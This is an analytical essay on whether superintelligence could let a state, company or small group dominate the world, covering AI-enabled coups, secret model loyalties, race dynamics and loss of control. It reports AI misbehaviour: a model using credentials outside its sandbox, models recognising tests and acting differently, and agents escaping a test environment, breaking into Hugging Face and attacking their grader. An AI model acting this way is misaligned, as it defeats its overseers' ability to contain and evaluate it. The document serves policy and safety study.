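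The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the best-known case of a country not using a huge advantage to stop a rival. Predictions of how soon others would get the bomb crucially influenced policy, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarises a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann among those who at times favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea was widespread among American planners, but that leaders often spoke of it cryptically because striking first offended a powerful national ideal. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic weapons under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The United States was also weaker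 than its monopoly suggests. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), it lacked parts for the estimated 400 bombs it needed to defeat the Soviet Union, and lacked teams to assemble the few it had. Its planners thought the Soviet army could reach the Rhine within a day. One war plan, described in *The inception of the U.S.-led nuclear alliance system*, called for dropping 133 bombs on about 70 Soviet cities over 30 days, but the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. The case reflects both reluctance and weakness, so it can't show what a president with a thousand bombs would have done.

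Superintelligence might remove some of the reasons states hold back from seizing dominance. According to Bostrom, as reported in Dialogue Review, governments avoid risking what they already have, struggle to keep their own side united, and are deterred by the harm to people and the expense. A state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone would face much less of both. It might also need the agreement of far fewer people. A superintelligence could also help its owner produce everything else needed for dominance, whereas the first atomic bombs could not help build more bombs.

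In one respect, the leader would be in a weaker position than Truman was in 1946, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with then, whereas China and Russia have them now. A short lead also leaves little time to decide whether to use it. If the leader is three months ahead and its government spends those months arguing, it may lose the opportunity without having decided to forgo it.

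### Whether a country, a company or a few people would hold the power

The first superintelligence would probably belong to someone more specific than a country, although politicians speak of the first country to build it. Yoshua Bengio writes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that it could tip the balance in favour of a few "companies, countries or individuals". Whoever controlled the first superintelligence might use it to hold back every competitor, at home as well as abroad.

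At present, companies build the most advanced AI. A company has no army or nuclear weapons, and it depends on a state for electricity, courts and police. The government can tax it, regulate it or take it over. To turn its lead into military power, a company would have to work with the government, replace the government or build weapons secretly. It may also have shareholders and customers around the world, which gives it a reason to sell abroad what its government would prefer to keep at home. So an American company's lead gives the United States a lead only if the company and the government cooperate.

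Foreign governments may assume that a company's AI serves a state before they know whether it does. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power, though it was a London company with an American owner. The US government has also offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million.

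If a government ran the project, it would control both the AI and the armed forces, which would simplify the military part of the argument. Bengio thinks outright nationalisation unlikely for now and discusses partnerships in which companies would work under government security. A government project could keep secrets better, but it would be subject to elections, budgets and disputes between agencies, which make a policy of permanent dominance harder to sustain. It would also put the AI within reach of a head of government who wanted to escape those limits. Bengio warns of a self-coup, in which a leader who took office legally seizes powers that the law doesn't allow.

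In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group might use AI to take over a country. People who seize or abuse power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to help. AI that replaced them would remove this check. For example, a head of state could openly deploy military robots that obeyed only him.

The leaders of an AI company could give their systems a secret loyalty to themselves. If those systems helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, until governments and armies were using AIs that secretly served the company's leaders. A coup would not require every robot in the army to be disloyal, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups. A group might also seize power without secret loyalties if it alone could use the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

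Unlike a state, a small group seeking dominance through a coup has to defeat its own country's institutions before it faces any foreign power. At that stage, its lead over other domestic laboratories and the government's own experts matters more than its lead over China. It also doesn't have to locate nuclear-armed submarines, because a government can hardly use nuclear weapons against conspirators in its own capital. If the coup succeeds, the group inherits the country's nuclear arsenal and its lead in AI.

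The group might quickly lose its lead. Engineers could flee or sabotage the data centres, allies could stop supplying chips, and a civil war could easily last longer than three months. Once the group was secure, however, it would face no elections and have few members who might change their minds. Even then, Dialogue Review notes that a winning faction can always split, and two people who each command half the robots could fight a very destructive war.

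Rendall and colleagues make a related argument that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. They are responding to Aschenbrenner, who fears lasting totalitarian rule from Beijing. If such dictators took power, the United States would nominally dominate the world, but most Americans would be dominated too.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AIs to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These measures would make it harder for one person to take over. They would also give more people the power to object if the government tried to dominate the rest of the world indefinitely.

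Who could use the AI to gain a decisive advantage depends partly on how long they would need to control it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee could gain one with a few hours of control, or a military coup with a few days. A cyberattack might be possible in that time. The slower ways around nuclear deterrence would take years, and conspirators could hardly hide work on that scale from their own government unless they already controlled that government.

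## Whether the claim assumes that superintelligence can be controlled

A government, an AI company or a group of conspirators could use superintelligence to dominate the world only if the AI did what they wanted. People who make the claim often assume that whoever owns a superintelligence could use it to do anything it is capable of. If the AI disobeys, their arguments about weapons, factories and nuclear deterrence may still be right, but they would then describe what the AI could do to every country, including the one that built it.

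Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat the armed forces of the great powers would by definition endanger the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Anyone who becomes more confident that superintelligence could defeat China should therefore expect worse consequences if the United States couldn't control it.

Rendall and colleagues explain how control could fail. Developers train an AI partly by rewarding it for good results, but the reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers can also see what an AI does in training without knowing why. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants to earn rewards could behave identically until they got a good chance to cheat. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm people without being hostile, because power and resources would help it achieve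 almost any goal and people might be in the way.

Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

An AI could ruin a state's plans without taking over the world. Rendall and colleagues relay a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence might send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them attain world domination. The leading state would then lose its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower failure, in which every AI does what its user intends but people keep handing over more decisions to AIs because anyone who refuses falls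 behind. A state could end up nominally dominant while nobody in its government could change what the AIs were doing.

### How the main writers treat control

Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control of superintelligence seriously but expects people to be able to prevent it. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the leading state could "cash in" parts of its lead by putting extra work, or a large share of its chips, into alignment. He thinks a safety treaty with China is fanciful, because a government that understood the danger would also understand how much it could gain by breaking the treaty.

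One of his own warnings makes this plan look harder. He writes that if China stole an automated AI researcher from an American laboratory and took fewer precautions, it could get through the intelligence explosion faster and reach superintelligence first. On his account, caution slows a country down, so the least careful country may win a close race.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that the leading state will control its superintelligence, since they think a rival's superintelligence would be a threat whether or not the rival controlled it. They call getting current AIs to follow instructions a "tame" technical problem, and steering a population of AIs that are rapidly improving one another a "wicked" one. They also fear that officials in a race might accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Ten per cent is more than 30,000 times the limit that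 the Manhattan Project's scientists set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

Sytsma's economic model for RAND leaves out failures of control. This is a reasonable simplification in a study of growth, but it affects the most dramatic results most. Nearly all of those results involved an intelligence explosion, when control is most doubtful.

Official documents mostly don't discuss whether a state could control superintelligence. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme for "acquiring" AGI, a word that suits a weapon better than a system that might resist its owner. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 does recommend research on making AI easier to understand and control. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Trump's September 2026 safety accord with AI companies, and his call for some caution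 in December, suggest that this may be changing.

### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman make the best-known argument that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would have to be true.

The winner's AI would have to beat today's armies, the other advanced AIs that existed by then, and any plausible coalition of countries using those AIs. Katzke and Futerman infer that AI would have to improve extremely fast at around the level of superintelligence, or rivals would stay close enough to defend themselves. But control is hardest when AI improves very fast. A method that works on one AI may fail on an AI many times as capable, and the developer would have little time to find a new method. Competition would make this worse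 by drawing people and chips away from safety research.

A leader might try to avoid the problem by pulling ahead gradually. Katzke and Futerman consider this less likely to work, because the losing states would foresee the result and could steal the technology or intervene. The benefits of gradual progress also tend to spread across borders. The leader could move faster to keep rivals from matching it, but it may not survive doing so.

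Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if racing makes AI development twice as fast, each generation of AI is available for safety research for only half as long before a better one replaces it. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it has not built an AI more capable than it knows how to handle. Tests can show that the developer is about to build such an AI, but this is useful only if the developer can stop, and in a close race it may feel unable to.

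Two hypothetical cases show the tension. In both, the leader is three months ahead of its rival and needs two months to adapt its safety methods each time its AI doubles in capability.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Time for capability to double | 6 months | 1 month |
| Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's | 1.4 | 8 |
| Time available for safety work during three doublings | 18 months | 3 months |
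| Safety work needed for three doublings | 6 months | 6 months |
| Safety work left unfinished | None | 3 months |

In the slow case the leader can keep its AI safe, but an AI 1.4 times as capable as the rival's is unlikely to conquer anyone. In the fast case the leader's AI is eight times as capable as the rival's, but the leader doesn't yet know how to control it. The leader could stop for three months to finish the safety work, but the rival would catch up in that time.

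A state could still come to dominate even if faster progress makes superintelligence harder to control. Suppose that a lead has a 5 per cent chance of being decisive if progress is slow and a 60 per cent chance if it is fast, while the chance of keeping control is 90 per cent if progress is slow and 40 per cent if it is fast. The probability that a state comes to dominate is then about 5 per cent with slow progress and 24 per cent with fast progress. Fast progress makes dominance by a state much more likely, but it is even more likely, at 36 per cent, to produce an AI that is powerful enough to dominate the world and that no state controls.

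The argument is therefore stronger as a case against racing than as a refutation of the claim. Even then, it depends on what a government wants. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders expect a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If the leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20 per cent risk, so they will build. They would hold back if they could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasise agreements that each side can verify.

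They assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that badly wanted to rule the world might race even if it were sure that nobody else would. If it valued domination at W times the value of a world without superintelligence, and counted disaster as zero, racing would look better to it whenever

p × W > 1,

where p is its chance of keeping control. At a 50 per cent chance of control, domination would have to be worth more than twice as much to it as the world without superintelligence. At 90 per cent, it would have to be worth only about 11 per cent more.

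### Whether a lead can pay for safety

Aschenbrenner's answer to the problem is a longer lead. In the fast case, a leader with a two-year lead could stop for three months and still be far ahead. But today's leads in AI models are mostly between two and ten months, and a month spent on safety can't also be used to win a war. A leader that needs six months to make its AI safe and another six to turn it into superior weapons needs a one-year lead to finish both before its rival has an equally good AI.

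America's advantage in chips may help more than its lead in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Parrack argues that the United States could use some of this computing power for safety and security and still do research at least as fast as China.

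Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory can do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one. If so, it could slow to roughly half speed and keep its lead. If a dangerous level of capability was two years away at full speed, it would be 3.8 years away at the slower pace, giving safety researchers almost two extra years. This is a much better option than using up a lead of a few months, but it works only if the 1.9 figure is right and China can't steal or copy the results. The steady public gap between American and Chinese models gives some reason to doubt both conditions.

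Being careful may also slow a laboratory less than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and that the company told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A laboratory that avoided such accidents might lose little time by going more slowly. Followers might slow down too, if they depend on American models to make progress. The Substack essay *America First* describes this as plausible for foreign open-weight models, though speculative.

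Money and computing power can't speed up every safety measure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that legislation, public debate and international agreements take time, especially in democracies. A country may need years to decide who is allowed to give an AI instructions, even though a company can train the AI to follow them within a few months.

### Whether alignment might prove easy

If alignment is easy, the tension between speed and safety largely disappears. One reason for hope is that AI could speed up safety research as much as everything else. In the fast case above, capability doubles six times as quickly as in the slow case, while safety work continues at the same pace. If safety work also became six times as fast, adapting to each doubling would take ten days instead of two months, leaving the leader time to spare.

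The danger comes from capability improving faster than safety. Fast progress doesn't necessarily cause this, but there are good reasons to expect it to. An AI working to make another AI more capable can clearly measure its success by test scores, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI can be trusted with an army. People also have to trust the AI that does the safety research, because having it work six times as fast won't help if it has hidden goals.

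Evidence from autumn 2026 about current models is encouraging. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The large fall suggests that developers can quickly correct at least some kinds of bad behaviour.

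The tests may not show how the model behaves elsewhere. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to say it suspected it was being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Rendall and colleagues, leading models can often tell when developers are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

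Rare misbehaviour is much harder to rule out when a model can often tell that it is being tested. Suppose that a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. Testers would need about 300 unsuspecting cases to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If the model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, they would have to run about 7,500 tests to get 300 such cases. A model that suspects a test may behave as it would anywhere else, but testers can't establish this from the test results alone.

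Serious failures have also happened outside such tests. In summer 2026, as Parrack and Amodei describe, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the system grading them.

None of this evidence comes from superintelligence. People can still check much of what today's models do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers expect most current alignment techniques to work only up to a certain level of capability. Success with Mythos 5.2 makes it more likely that developers will be able to control the next few generations of models, but it is weaker evidence that they could control an AI whose plans no human can follow.

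Dominance requires an AI that obeys the state, which is different from an AI that behaves well. Rendall and colleagues mention a suggestion, which they consider contested, that a superintelligence might come to hold the values people would hold if they were impartial and perfectly rational. Such an AI might be very safe to live with but could refuse to help one country rule the others. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. If developers succeed in making AIs that won't take part in conquest, alignment will prevent dominance.

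### Whether control has to last

A state might not need perfect control of its superintelligence, or control for very long. If it could disable its rivals' forces within a month, the AI would have to obey for only that month. If the chance of losing control were 1 per cent each year, the state would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping control throughout a five-year campaign.

The state might also win with an AI that is capable enough to defeat a rival but not capable enough to escape its developer's control. Katzke and Futerman's comparison between the two countries' armed forces is less decisive here than it first appears. The developer, unlike the rival, owns the chips, can inspect the AI and change its training, and can have other AIs watch it, so containing a dangerous AI may be easier than defending against it.

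This reply is persuasive for a short campaign against a weak opponent. Against a strong opponent, the state would have to use a more capable AI and give it more freedom to act. An AI that had to ask permission before every step in a cyberattack would lose much of its speed. The state would also have to give the AI access to weapons, networks and secret plans, which it could use if it ever turned on the state.

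Partial control is riskier when a state uses many copies of the same AI. Suppose a state uses 10,000 AI agents in a war, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of serious disobedience. The chance that at least one disobeys is about 63 per cent. The others could probably stop a single rogue agent. But copies of the same AI share the same flaws, so a situation that leads one to disobey might lead thousands to do so. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together, and Amodei describes some of them as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group.

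A period of good behaviour is also weak evidence of control. An AI with its own goals would have reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to win, so its developers would see the same obedience as from a loyal AI. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success could make governments and companies complacent, much as the absence of nuclear war has made people assume that deterrence will always work.

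To dominate permanently, a state would need lasting control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI might be safe and a later, more powerful system might not be. The winning state would have to control every later AI it built, or stop building better ones. Stopping would be easier without rivals, so victory could make control easier to maintain. But the state would first have to win with an AI it had built in a hurry.

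### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei tries to gain more time for safety without giving up the American lead. He thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because AI was then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger systems. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

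He worries most about faster progress from AI improving AI, and about the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He sees the problem as wider than OpenAI, because similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

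Amodei proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

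*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

Amodei wants a year or two, but the United States leads in models by only months. It could gain the extra time only by using its advantage in chips, as Parrack suggests, by slowing China down, or by getting China to agree to slow down as well.

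Amodei wrote in a second essay, published on 30 November, that people could make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He describes Amodei's position as a theory that careful management and moderate caution will be enough, but agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

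Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that the American lead is nearly long enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect very rapid progress, and think it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would want the United States to continue as slowly as it could without losing.

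Lifland estimates that some of the proposed measures would gain little time. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for AI research. According to the group's model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. If only American companies waited, the second delay would erase roughly their entire current lead over Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it continued, the two delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. Anthropic has also postponed a large training run by six weeks, but the group estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. These are median results from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks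 the last one is slightly too low.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's warning about China incomplete because Amodei doesn't say what China would lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a slightly better model would give China military domination. Bauschard writes that a Chinese cyberweapon that American systems couldn't detect or recover from would be a serious threat, but because of that gap rather than China's place in a ranking.

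Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that it will remain an obedient tool of governments. The accusation is partly unfair, because Amodei considers both possibilities. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

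But Amodei treats the two countries differently. In the same passage he describes American companies as "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese projects would run, although the incidents that alarmed him happened at American companies. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. Amodei's proposals for evaluators and slower progress are meant to make that control more likely, but they don't show that the United States already has it.

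Other critics doubt that the plan would work politically. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition encourages recklessness but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objects that Amodei can't expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". If the letter is right, his language makes it harder to reach the agreement that could provide more time than the American lead does.
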